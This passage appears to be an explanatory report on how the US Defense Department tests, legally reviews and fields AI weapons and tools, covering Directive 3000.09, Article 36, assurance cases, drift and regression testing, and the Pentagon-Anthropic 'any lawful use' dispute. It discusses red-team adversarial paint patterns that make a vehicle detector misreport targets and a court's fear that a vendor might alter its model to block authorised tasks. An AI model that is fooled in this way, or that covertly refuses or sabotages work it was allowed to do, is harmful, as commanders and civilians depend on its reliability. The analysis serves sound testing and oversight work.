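The lawyer asks whether a treaty or customary law bans this type of weapon, whether its design causes needless suffering, and whether forces can direct it at a military target. For most AI weapons the last question matters most, and the standard is low. As an example of a weapon that fails it, lawyers often cite the bombs Japan sent across the Pacific on free-floating balloons in the Second World War, because nobody could aim them. If the invented vehicle detector cued a weapon and mistook one civilian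 truck in 50 for a military one, it would still be far more discriminating than a balloon, and a lawyer would be unlikely to find every use of it unlawful.

Test results are more useful for deciding what conditions to attach to an approval, such as a ban on using the weapon near towns. In its 2006 guide to weapons reviews, the International Committee of the Red Cross advised reviewers to consider the accuracy and reliability of the targeting mechanism. For the hypothetical detector, a lawyer would need to know the error rates for civilian vehicles in each kind of terrain, the results against decoys, and exactly which version was tested. An overall recall of 95% would be of little help because it doesn't measure errors on civilian vehicles.

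In its 2024 manual, the U.S. Department of Defense does not tell testers to send test results to the reviewing lawyer. A programme can fix this by listing the legal review in its test strategy as one of the decisions that need evidence, and by asking the lawyer, before testing begins, what to measure.

The closest treaty rule is Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. States that have joined the protocol must determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be illegal "in some or all circumstances". The United States has not joined, although it began requiring weapons reviews in 1974. The two systems ask similar questions but differ in several ways:

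| | Article 36 | US weapons review |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the duty | A treaty | Department policy, which the department can change |
| What it covers | Weapons, means and methods of warfare | Weapons and weapon systems |
| When it starts | When a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a weapon | Before acquisition, and earlier for some weapons |
| Required accuracy | No figure | No figure |

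The difference in coverage could matter for software. The image-sorting version of the invented detector does not fire weapons, so a US programme could reasonably exclude it from the weapons review, even if its reports eventually lead to attacks. The legal scholar Klaudia Klonowska has argued that states should review decision-support systems under Article 36 because such systems can shape decisions about using force.

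The department also wants some legal reviews to go faster. Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth signed a memo on counter-drone systems on 28 September 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Under the memo, lawyers should complete reviews of these weapons within ten days of receiving the required information. Officials must also use test results that another service or agency has already cleared, if commanders face the same threat. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reported in November that Hegseth had since issued a corrected copy. It is unclear whether the ten-day limit changed.

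Ten days is enough time to read a good test report but not to arrange a missing test, so the definition of required information matters a great deal. Suppose an interceptor passed its tests at a remote desert base. A lawyer could learn little from those results about how often it would chase a police helicopter over a city, even if the enemy drones were identical in both places.

### Which weapons Directive 3000.09 covers

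The U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), adds rules for weapons that do part of the targeting themselves. An *autonomous* weapon can select and engage targets without further human intervention once someone activates it. It still counts as autonomous if an operator watches it and can stop it. A *semi-autonomous* weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not.

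The same model can therefore fall into different categories:

| Use of the invented detector | Category | Which rules apply |
|---|---|---|
| Sorts images from an unarmed drone | Outside the directive | Other test rules only |
| Proposes targets to a crew, who choose each one | Semi-autonomous | The directive's testing rules |
| Guides a missile to a tank formation that an operator selected | Semi-autonomous | The directive's testing rules |
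| Guides a missile to any tank of a certain model within an area | Autonomous | The testing rules and, normally, senior review |

The directive also excludes cyber weapons, mines, unguided munitions and munitions that an operator guides by hand.

Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* points out that some weapons can operate autonomously, but forces treat them as semi-autonomous purely because of doctrine and policy. The category depends on how the department intends to use the weapon. If, in a trial of the hypothetical weapon cue, crews approve 99% of targets within one second, they may not actually be choosing the targets. Testers could check by inserting false targets and counting how many the crews reject.

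All these weapons must be designed to leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" about when and how to use force. The directive does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each shot. A commander could exercise judgement by choosing the area, the time and the type of target before activating an autonomous weapon. Tests can show whether the weapon stays within those limits and whether operators understand its status and can deactivate it. How much judgement is appropriate is a matter of law and policy, which tests cannot settle. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) credits the department with taking the need for policies seriously but calls the directive an inadequate response to the legal, ethical, accountability and security risks.

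### Testing against an enemy who adapts

The directive's testing rules apply to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons regardless of how the department buys them or whether they are on the oversight list. Testing must be realistic enough to give sufficient confidence that the weapon works against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". This partly closes the gap for systems without a live fire programme. For example, the programme manager for a small weapon that uses the invented detector could hardly claim to meet this standard if nobody had tried to fool the model.

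However, people can disagree about what is "practicable". A manager could exclude a paint pattern from testing because designing it requires full knowledge of the model, which the manager argues no enemy has. A red team could reply that an enemy could gain that knowledge by capturing just one drone. The directive does not set a required number of trials or a maximum attack success rate. It makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but does not specify them.

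The department's definition of failure in the directive includes the effects of decoys, jamming, spoofing and cyber attacks, as well as malfunctions and human error. Programmes must reduce the risk of unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting mission objectives. The mission requirement sensibly prevents a weapon from meeting the standard by never firing, but someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

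Testers must also confirm that developers can rapidly reprogram the weapon's autonomy algorithms on new input data. For the hypothetical detector, they could give the developer 500 images of a new decoy and time the correction. If retraining takes three days and retesting takes nine, units would wait 12 days for a safe fix, so reporting only the retraining time would be misleading.

Changes made after initial operational testing need their own tests, mainly to check that critical safety features still work. The directive emphasizes *operating states*, such as searching, waiting for approval and attacking, and the list of permitted moves between them. A weapon with five states has at most 20 (5 × 4) moves between them, so testers can check them all. If an update let the invented weapon go straight from searching to attacking, the operational test office could require a new test of the whole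 system.

This method suits hand-written control software better than learned models. A retrained detector could start misclassifying buses as missile launchers without adding a state or changing any permitted move. Testers would have to rerun their image tests to find the problem.

### Senior review, exemptions and waivers

Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. They look for different evidence each time:

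| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | Under secretary for policy, under secretary for research and engineering, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretary for policy, under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Human judgement | The design makes it possible | Demonstrations with the interface, training and doctrine support it |
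| Testing | Plans for realistic tests, including enemy action | Results of those tests, and proof that developers can reprogram the weapon quickly |
| Legal review | Preliminary | Complete |

The director of the operational test office is not an approver but has a representative on the working group that supports the approvers. The approvers rely on a preliminary legal review before development, when there may be no test results from the finished system. At that point, a lawyer can still influence the tests, for example by asking for results on ambulances.

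Several kinds of weapon do not need senior review:

- Semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which the department intends them to act autonomously.
- Weapons that an operator supervises while they defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or mass attacks, and that target equipment rather than people. A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles is a typical example.
- Supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles in the same way against equipment.
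- Autonomous weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

Weapons covered by these exemptions must still be tested and reviewed for legality. An approved weapon needs a new senior review if changes to its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected countermeasures take it outside the earlier approval. This rule is hard to apply to a model that the developer retrains every two weeks. The department could limit disputes by agreeing in advance on what would trigger another review, such as a rise of more than one percentage point in the share of civilian vehicles wrongly reported.

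In urgent cases, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review. A waiver should not remove the directive's general testing rules or the services' duty to conduct legal reviews, because these are in separate provisions. Section 1061 of the fiscal 2026 defence act covers the notification of waivers and adds provisions on legal reviews to an earlier law on autonomous weapons, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

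It is difficult to judge how well the reviews work. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that the department refused to discuss the review of any particular weapon, so outsiders cannot tell whether senior officials have rejected a weapon because of poor test results.

The rules may also have changed. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* explains that on 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The update was due in early September. In August, the department's *Other Official Documents Related to the Law of War* still listed the January 2023 version, and no replacement appears to be public.

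Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth that a rapid update to the rules could endanger US troops and allies. He asked how the department would reduce the risks if the new version shortened testing or limited commanders' use of judgement. Annual revision could help the rules keep up with AI, but a programme that takes three years to test a weapon might have to meet several versions of the rules.

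### Turning the law of war into measurements

*Distinction* requires forces to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. *Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage expected. *Precautions* are the feasible steps that attackers must take to verify targets and reduce harm to civilians. Testers can measure some of the facts that these judgements require:

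| Principle | Useful measurements | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Share of civilian vehicles that the system reports as military | Legal status that does not show in an image |
| Proportionality | How far the weapon's effects spread, and how often crews notice bystanders | The value of the target, and how much harm is excessive |
| Precautions | Time left to cancel an attack, and errors with and without a second sensor | Whether a precaution is feasible in the middle of a battle |

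Results for **distinction** depend heavily on where the unit uses the weapon, although distinction looks easiest to measure. Suppose the invented detector reports 90% of military trucks and 2% of civilian trucks as targets. In a desert with 50 of each, it makes an average of 45 correct reports and one wrong one, so about 2% of its reports are wrong. In a town with five military and 1,000 civilian trucks, it makes an average of 4.5 correct reports and 20 wrong ones, so about 82% are wrong. If a crew in the town accepts 98% of the correct reports and rejects 90% of the wrong ones, about 31% of the targets it approves are civilian.

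A commander who knew only the 2% error rate could badly misjudge the danger in the town. The commander also needs estimates of how many civilian vehicles are there and how well crews reject the system's mistakes under pressure.

The labels in the test data can also differ from the legal categories, because the labels describe a vehicle's type, while its legal status depends partly on its use. A civilian truck carrying shells to the front may be a lawful target, while a military ambulance collecting wounded soldiers is not. A detector could therefore match every label in its test set and still propose unlawful targets. Testers can include ambulances and converted civilian trucks, but no set of images can cover every way a vehicle's status might change.

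**Proportionality** requires weighing expected civilian harm against anticipated military advantage, and tests of a detector do not cover that judgment. Suppose the detector correctly finds a military truck beside a house, and the commander estimates a 10% chance that a strike would kill three civilians inside, an expected harm of 0.3 deaths. That harm might be acceptable if the truck is about to launch missiles at a crowded base but excessive if it has broken down far from the fighting, even though the detector's false alarm rate is the same in both cases.

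The false alarm rate counts mistaken targets, but proportionality mainly concerns civilians near a real target, so the rate does not measure incidental harm. The hypothetical detector was trained to find vehicles, and its score does not show whether anyone would notice the family in the house. Lawyers also assess each attack separately. An attack that the commander expected to cause excessive harm is unlawful even if the average error rate across 1,000 attacks is low.

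The false alarm rate still helps a commander decide how much to trust a report and whether to seek more information. Legal writers can disagree about whether the risk of misidentification belongs under proportionality or under distinction and precautions, but the commander has to consider it either way.

Testing may help most with **precautions**, because testers can compare the available ways of carrying out an attack. Suppose that in a trial, crews using one camera approve strikes on ten of 100 civilian vehicles, and similar crews using a second camera approve four. If the second camera is available and using it would not endanger the mission, the result is strong evidence that the commander should use it.

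Testers can also measure whether a crew has time to cancel a strike. If an operator of the invented weapon needs eight seconds to recognise a bus and three to cancel, the bus has to appear at least 11 seconds before impact. Crews might cancel in time in 27 of 30 independent trials with a bus, which is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 73% to 98%. The law does not set a required percentage, but the result could justify a rule against firing near busy roads.

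### Does a known weakness to manipulation affect legality?

If an enemy paints its trucks so that the hypothetical detector misses them, the weapon becomes less useful, but civilians are not necessarily in more danger. Suppose instead that a red team finds a pattern that makes the detector report a civilian van as a missile launcher 40% of the time, up from 2%. If crews reject 90% of the false reports, they would approve strikes on 4% of vans with the pattern, compared with 0.2% of vans without it. Suppose also that the programme has no fix and the department wants to field the weapon.

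Some legal scholars would probably say that this weakness limits where units may use the weapon but does not make it unlawful. Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, then at the US Naval War College, argued in 2013 that even an autonomous weapon that cannot distinguish civilians from combatants can be lawful in some environments, such as a remote desert without civilians. On this view, a lawyer could approve the hypothetical weapon on condition that units keep it away from civilian traffic.

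Other scholarship supports giving a known weakness more legal weight. Rebecca Crootof wrote in 2016 that autonomous weapons may do things that look like war crimes without anyone having acted intentionally or recklessly. A test report on the van pattern would make it harder to claim that no one was reckless, because a commander who had read it and still sent the weapon into a town full of vans might well be. Jonathan Kwik proposed in 2024 that foreseeable harm should help determine when legal responsibility moves from an AI system's user to the person who deploys a countermeasure against it. The enemy could therefore bear responsibility for marking the vans, though it is less clear how to divide responsibility when both sides knew what would happen.

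These answers conflict less than they appear to, because Schmitt and Thurnher consider whether *any* lawful use exists, while Crootof and Kwik examine responsibility for actual harm. It is harder to decide whether to approve a weapon that is safe only in empty deserts but that the department is buying for use in cities. A reviewer who considers only whether some lawful use exists would approve it, but one who considers the expected use, including the enemy's likely countermeasures, could refuse or demand a fix. The second approach seems better, because limiting the weapon to empty deserts would protect few civilians if units could not follow that limit on their normal missions.

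The department can also reject the weapon on policy grounds without finding it unlawful. Directive 3000.09 requires the services to design AI weapons to be resilient against adversarial attacks and spoofing, so the van pattern could be a reason to refuse approval.

Legal judgements about an attack depend largely on the information reasonably available to the commander at the time. A programme manager might therefore prefer not to discover a weakness that would restrict the weapon's use. Mandatory independent testing reduces that risk, but only if the results reach the unit. In the case of the hypothetical weapon, putting the results in a classified annex would do little to protect people in a van if the crew's commander could not read it.

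### The status of the ethical principles

In February 2020, the Secretary of Defense adopted five ethical principles for AI. The department restates them in Directive 3000.09, and testers can examine parts of each:

| Principle | Main idea | Possible test on the invented detector |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | People use judgement and care and remain responsible | Check whether the log shows who approved each target |
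| Equitable | The department takes steps to minimise unintended bias | Compare false reports on farm trucks, buses and delivery vans |
| Traceable | Relevant staff understand the technology, and can audit its data and methods | Ask an outside engineer to reconstruct one decision from the records |
| Reliable | AI has well-defined uses, and testing covers those uses throughout its life | Repeat the tests after an update or a move to new terrain |
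| Governable | People can disengage or deactivate a system that behaves unexpectedly | Cause a fault and time how long the crew takes to stop the weapon |

In May 2021, the Deputy Secretary of Defense added six tenets for applying the principles. They cover governance, users' trust in AI, its development and purchase, the validation of requirements, cooperation with outside partners, and the workforce. Most of them concern how the department manages AI, so a tester could examine a programme's compliance but would have difficulty scoring it.

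The principles and tenets are policy rather than statute, so a Secretary can change or withdraw them without a vote in Congress, and breaking one does not automatically violate the law of war. They still have practical force because the department has included the principles in binding documents. In its 2024 manual, the department expects testers to consider the principles in the test strategy and when they judge effectiveness and suitability, but the manual contains no pass mark for any of them.

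### "Any lawful use" and the dispute with Anthropic

An order of 9 January 2026 directed the department to require AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* adds that the order implied a reassessment of the department's earlier restraints. The contract term establishes what a vendor permits, but it is no evidence that a model can do a particular job. The principle of reliability calls for well-defined uses and testing for those uses, so a model tested only for drafting contracts would need new tests before a unit relied on it to propose targets.

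The department started using Anthropic's Claude language models in March 2025 and demanded in September that they be available for all lawful uses, according to the company's account in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Anthropic agreed to remove its other restrictions but refused to drop those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On 27 February 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). In March the department designated the company a supply-chain risk under two procurement laws.

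The department's main argument is that a vendor's restrictions could stop a model from working during a lawful mission. A federal appeals court in Washington accepted this argument on 25 September by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority thought the department reasonably feared Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to prevent tasks the department considered authorised and necessary. The judges did not question the company's good intentions but considered them irrelevant to the definition of a supply-chain risk.

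Anthropic argues that the law targets hostile foreign actors, that the department bypassed required procedures, and that the designation punished the company for its views on AI safety. The dissenting judge concluded that a contractor that openly enforces its restrictions is not the kind of risk the law covers, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (apparently a copy of an ABC News report). In August, a federal judge in California struck down the designation under the other procurement law, finding no articulable basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its model.

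Testing could settle part of this disagreement. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in February 2026 that the most advanced models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. Testers could examine this claim about performance for a specific weapon and mission, although the 2024 manual has no procedures for generative AI. They could also measure how often a model refuses lawful requests. If the invented patrol-report assistant refused none of 300 independent requests, testers could be 95% confident that its true refusal rate was below about 1%.

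That result would apply only to the version tested and to similar requests. It would not show what the vendor might change in the next update, which was the majority's main concern. The department could reduce that risk by keeping a fixed copy of the model on its own computers and testing each update before accepting it. This would not resolve the disagreement about who should decide which lawful uses are too dangerous.

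Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to reconsider the September ruling. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending on 20 November, and Morse expected the full court to agree to rehear the case (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). In the meantime, the department can keep removing Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it for defence work. These cases concern procurement law and free speech, so even a final ruling would probably not settle whether a weapon that relied on Claude was lawful or what testing it would need.

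## Deciding to field a system and monitoring it afterwards

Even if lawyers find that forces can use a system lawfully, an official must still decide whether it works well enough to give to units. For most programmes this official is the milestone decision authority, but new autonomous weapons usually also need senior review.

### What the decision-maker receives

Test organisations report on AI in the same way as on other systems, because the Department of Defense added no special format in the 2024 manual. A verdict such as "effective, with limitations" is of little use to an official who has to decide where a unit may use the system. A better report links each weak result to a limit on use. For the invented drone detector, part of it might read:

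| Test result | Limit on use | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Finds 95% of vehicles in clear air but 71% in heavy haze | Analysts search hazy images themselves | Nobody notices the haze thickening |
| No tests over snow | No use over snow | The unit has to move north at short notice |
| Misses 40% of trucks with a certain paint pattern | A second sensor checks the most important roads | The enemy also paints trucks on other roads |

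Some of these limits are hard for a tired analyst to follow. Software could help by measuring each image's contrast and warning the analyst when it drops.

*Residual risk* is the risk that remains after fixes and limits. The department's safety standard defines risk as a combination of a mishap's severity and likelihood. By long-standing practice, the programme manager accepts low and medium safety risks, a more senior executive accepts serious ones, and the service's top acquisition official accepts high ones. Another official accepts the cyber risk of connecting the system to a network. Edwards (2026) reports on the trade site ExecutiveGov that the Army moved its decisions on releasing equipment to portfolio acquisition executives in July 2026. Each official could accept a modest risk without anyone considering how the risks combine.

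Approval can also be temporary or partial. The September 2026 memo on counter-drone systems tells officials to use interim, conditional or time-limited approvals when tests support a low or manageable risk, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. Such an approval would suit the invented detector, letting one squadron use it in clear weather for six months. But the memo also requires officials to explain every refusal in writing to a task force, and that extra work gives busy officials a reason to approve.

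### Building an assurance case

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to combine the separate judgements. Its authors work for CDAO, the research organisation MITRE and a Johns Hopkins University laboratory. They worry that a system can pass every specialist's check and still be unsafe. For example, penetration testers may look only for familiar software flaws while a safety board checks a robot's mechanical parts, and neither tests whether an altered image could make the robot swerve.

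In their process, the developers first define what the system is for, which claims about it must be true, what evidence would support them and who will review that evidence. The developers then test, fix and retest the system, and add the results to an *assurance case*, a structured argument that a claim is true. The main claim is always that the system, used within its defined scope, will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risk throughout its life. The system counts as assured once the relevant people accept the case for this claim, and remains assured only as long as monitoring continues to support it.

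A short case for the invented detector, which sorts images for analysts, might look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Main claim | By day and night over farmland, the detector helps analysts find vehicles without unacceptable risk |
| Argument | The claim holds if the detector finds at least 85% of vehicles both by day and at night, analysts reject most false reports, and the unit can quickly undo a bad update |
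| Evidence on the detector | It found the vehicle in 228 of 240 day images and 57 of 60 night images |
| Evidence on analysts | They rejected 95% of false reports over full shifts |
| Evidence on updates | In a drill, the unit restored the previous version in 20 minutes |
| Doubt | All 60 night images came from one flight along one road |

Specialists call a doubt that breaks the argument a *defeater*. If the night images were independent, 57 successes out of 60 would put the true rate above about 86% with 95% confidence, just enough for the claim. But if results from the same flight have a correlation of 0.5, the 60 images provide only about as much information as two independent trials (60 / (1 + 59 × 0.5) ≈ 2). The claim about night use then has almost no support, so the main claim fails too. The programme could limit the detector to daytime or collect night images from many more flights.

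The same doubt could have gone unnoticed in a long test report. In an assurance case, a reviewer can see which claim depends on those images and what has to change. But people who write a case tend to look for evidence that supports it, so a programme should assign somebody else to look for defeaters.

The framework sets no pass marks and leaves each organisation to decide which official accepts which risk, so a programme could choose an easy claim and fully support it. The authors expect clear requirements to speed up fielding, but they report no trial comparing programmes with and without the framework. They also acknowledge that programmes need more detail before they can apply it.

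### The 30-day target and the Barrier Removal Board

The Department of War (2026) set out to field AI much faster in its AI strategy of 9 January 2026, a six-page memo signed by Secretary Pete Hegseth. Hegseth ordered CDAO to arrange with vendors so that the department can deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release. Buyers must treat this as a primary criterion when choosing models. The target concerns *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose models, so it would affect the invented patrol-report assistant much more than the vehicle detector. The memo does not specify what testing must happen within the 30 days.

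Hegseth also told the under secretary for research and engineering to set up a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and has the power to waive non-statutory requirements. He listed test and evaluation among the areas where "blockers" slow experiments and fielding. The same under secretary oversees developmental testing and, after a reorganisation, CDAO. The under secretary's office is therefore responsible for speeding up AI, overseeing some of its tests and waiving rules about them.

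The procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman told WashingtonExec (2026) that the memo does not mention compensating controls, meaning safeguards that replace a waived requirement. For example, the board could waive a trial of the invented assistant but require experts to check 50 of its summaries each week for three months.

No individual waiver from the board appears to be public, so outsiders cannot tell whether it has waived important tests, removed duplicate paperwork or done very little.

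Public evidence on the pace of deployment is also limited. The department announced on 9 February 2026 that ChatGPT would join its GenAI.mil website, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Adds ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*. In June, *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in ‘early July’* (Kelley and Konkel, 2026) reported a summer launch date. MeriTalk's *DOD Rolls Out Secure Commercial AI Capabilities on GenAI.Mil* reports that ChatGPT went live together with Grok on 31 August, 203 days after the announcement. Adding a vendor takes more work than updating a model already on the site, so this delay does not show whether the department can meet its target for updates.

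Security approval may be a bigger obstacle than testing. In late October the under secretary asked an advisory board to study whether a common security authorisation for commercial AI on classified networks was feasible, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Orders Review of Commercial AI, Cloud on Classified Networks*. *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the department is also piloting AI agents to automate parts of the process. The agents might shorten the paperwork, but they would not supply missing evidence about how well a model works.

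### Which testing duties the board cannot waive

The board's power covers requirements that the department set for itself. Only Congress can remove a duty that it put into law, unless the law itself allows a waiver:

| Testing duty | Source | Can the board waive it? |
|---|---|---|
| Operational testing of a major weapon programme before full production | Section 4171 of Title 10 | No |
| Realistic live fire testing of covered systems and major munitions | Section 4172 of Title 10 | No, but the Secretary can by certifying to Congress |
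| Giving the director of operational testing access to results and records | Section 139 of Title 10 | No |
| Assessing all major AI systems by January 2028 | Section 1533 of the fiscal 2026 defence act | No |
| Independent test data, attacks on AI and a monitoring plan | The 2024 manual | Apparently yes |
| Testing AI weapons against enemies who adapt | Directive 3000.09 | Apparently yes |

The last two answers are uncertain because the documents give overlapping powers to different people. Under the 2024 manual, the director of the operational test office approves exceptions for programmes on the oversight list, and the manual cites several statutes as the basis for this power. Hegseth's memo does not cover disagreements between the board and the director. For a major weapon, the law also requires the director to approve the operational test plan. A director who thought the plan inadequate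 without an evasion attack could refuse to approve it, even if the board had waived the manual's rule.

Testing of the hypothetical detector would be much less protected if the department bought it as a small software product, because the board could probably waive the rules that require nearly all of that testing.

Congress has added AI duties, but many of the nearly two dozen AI provisions in the fiscal 2026 defense authorization act aim to speed up adoption (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026, *The NDAA*).

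### Is faster fielding worth the risk?

Hegseth mainly argues that delay is also dangerous. In the memo he wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". An enemy who adopts better models sooner may gain an advantage, and troops who use a system every day can find faults that testers missed. Hegseth wants feedback from operators within days, and then updates faster than the enemy can adapt. In a speech at SpaceX, he said the department now treated barriers in testing and other areas as "operational risks", according to the Department of War's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

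Suppose a unit encounters 500 vehicles a month. Its current version of the invented detector finds 80% of them, and a new version should find 92%. Waiting a month for tests means missing 60 vehicles that the new version would have found. But if the new version has a hidden fault and finds only 40%, using it untested for a month means missing 200 more vehicles than the old version would. If testing would catch the fault, releasing the new version immediately finds more vehicles on average only when the chance of a fault is below 60 / (60 + 200), or 23%.

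If the unit notices the fault and restores the old version within a week, it misses only about 50 extra vehicles. The threshold then rises to 60 / (60 + 50), or about 55%, so good monitoring makes fast release much easier to justify.

In this calculation, every error is counted as a missed vehicle. If the detector cued a weapon, a fault might kill civilians before anyone could restore the old version, and finding more vehicles later would not make up for that. The department's case is strongest for tools whose mistakes people can notice and correct, such as those that draft routine letters.

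Jordan Kane and Hamza Chaudhry criticised the strategy on 18 August 2026 in War on the Rocks, an online magazine about defence. They agree that many of the barriers should have been removed long ago, but argue that the department lacks the engineers, computers, data and test methods to evaluate models as fast as it wants to adopt them, and that the board cannot solve this by granting waivers. They report that a single security authorisation can take 12 to 18 months, and that the department missed its July deadline for first demonstrations of its priority AI projects.

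They also argue that rushing evaluation could slow adoption, because operators will avoid a model whose failures nobody has studied. This seems plausible for targeting but less so for office work. More than 1.7 million people had used GenAI.mil by the end of August, according to MeriTalk, although that figure includes people who tried it only once.

Kane and Chaudhry's most persuasive evidence concerns Maven, the department's AI targeting platform. In Army evaluations, Maven identified objects correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. These figures date from 2024 and concern object recognition, so they are a poor guide to current language models. But Maven also helped generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury, a US strike campaign. If the department has newer accuracy figures, it has not published them. Kane and Chaudhry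 are right that this is a serious gap for a system used on that scale.

Kane and Chaudhry are also concerned about who will do the testing. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump called for assurance of the AI that national security agencies adopt, but they object that he neither named an office to provide it nor directed funding to it. CDAO's responsible AI division had filled only three of its ten posts as of February, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). With so few people there, a programme facing a 30-day target could easily end up relying on the vendor's own test results.

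### Detecting drift

A system can get worse after fielding even if nobody updates it. This decline, called drift, can come from new terrain, a worn sensor or an enemy's new camouflage. Kapusta and colleagues add that a model still learning in service can drift because of its own changes.

The 2024 manual requires a plan to monitor for changes that may call for new tests. Test organisations must also make it possible to detect drift in time and support monitoring of the fielded system. The manual does not specify how often to check or how large a change should cause concern, so each programme has to decide.

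It is fairly easy to check whether the input data have changed. Suppose 80% of the images used to test the invented detector were taken by day and 20% at night, but the unit now takes half its images at night. One common measure, the population stability index, compares the expected share *e* of each kind of image with the actual share *a*:

index = Σ (*a* − *e*) × ln(*a* / *e*) = (0.5 − 0.8) × ln(0.5 / 0.8) + (0.5 − 0.2) × ln(0.5 / 0.2) = 0.42

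Analysts often treat a value above 0.25 as a large change. Such a change does not mean that the detector has become less accurate, because it may work just as well at night. A few painted trucks among thousands of ordinary images would also barely change the index.

Accuracy is harder to measure in the field because nobody has labelled the images. Analysts can check the detector's reports and count the false ones, but they rarely learn which vehicles it missed. To find out, they would have to search the images in which it reported nothing, which takes too long when vehicles are rare.

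The unit could instead fly over its own trucks, whose positions it already knows. Suppose it records 100 independent encounters a week and investigates whenever the detector misses ten or more. If recall is still 95%, this rule would cause a false alarm in about 3% of weeks. If recall has fallen to 85%, the unit would have about a 94% chance of noticing within the first week. However, the enemy's trucks may look different from the unit's own, which weakens this method.

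User reports can reveal problems that nobody planned to measure. A useful incident report for the detector would include the image, the model version, the weather, what the analyst did and what happened as a result. Programmes should interpret the number of reports cautiously, because users cannot report a missed truck unless they learn of it another way. A month without reports may mean that the detector worked well or that users did not have time to report problems.

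### Checking a retrained model

Developers often respond to drift by retraining the model on newer data. *Regression testing* repeats earlier tests after a change such as this to see whether anything that used to work has stopped working. Under the 2024 manual, testers are to automate these tests as much as possible.

Suppose the developer retrains the hypothetical detector on recent footage, mostly from daytime flights. Testers run the old and new versions on the same 300 images, each containing one vehicle. The night images now come from many flights, which removes the earlier doubt about them.

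| Images | Old version correct | Retrained version correct |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 228 of 240 (95.0%) | 236 of 240 (98.3%) |
| Night | 57 of 60 (95.0%) | 50 of 60 (83.3%) |
| All | 285 of 300 (95.0%) | 286 of 300 (95.3%) |

Overall accuracy rises slightly because the updated detector gets eight more day images right and seven fewer night images right. A programme that checked only overall accuracy would release the update, even though accuracy at night is now below the 85% that the assurance case requires.

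The effect on the mission depends on how often the unit flies at night. If half its images are taken at night, retraining lowers expected accuracy from 95% to about 91%. The retrained version is more accurate on average only if fewer than about 22% of the images are taken at night, since its expected accuracy, 98.3% − 15*x*%, equals 95% when the night share *x* is 0.22.

Testers should also check whether the drop in performance at night could be due to chance. Because both versions saw the same images, testers can look at the images where the results differ. Suppose the new version failed on seven night images that the old one got right, and fixed none. If each difference were equally likely to favour either version, the chance of a result this one-sided would be about 1.6% (2 × 0.5^7). If the new version failed on ten and fixed three, the net loss would still be seven, but the chance of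 a result at least that one-sided would be about 9%. Totals alone would not distinguish these cases, so keeping the result for every image gives much better evidence.

It is better to choose a few critical conditions before testing an update and collect enough images for each. Rejecting any update that does worse in any condition would block many good ones. If testers checked 20 independent conditions, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, a harmless update would fail at least one check 64% of the time (1 − 0.95^20).

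The unit in this example could also use the new version by day and the old one at night. On the test images, this combination would get 293 of 300 right, or 97.7%. But the software would have to choose the right version at dusk, and testers would need to check that too.

### Switching off, going back and retesting

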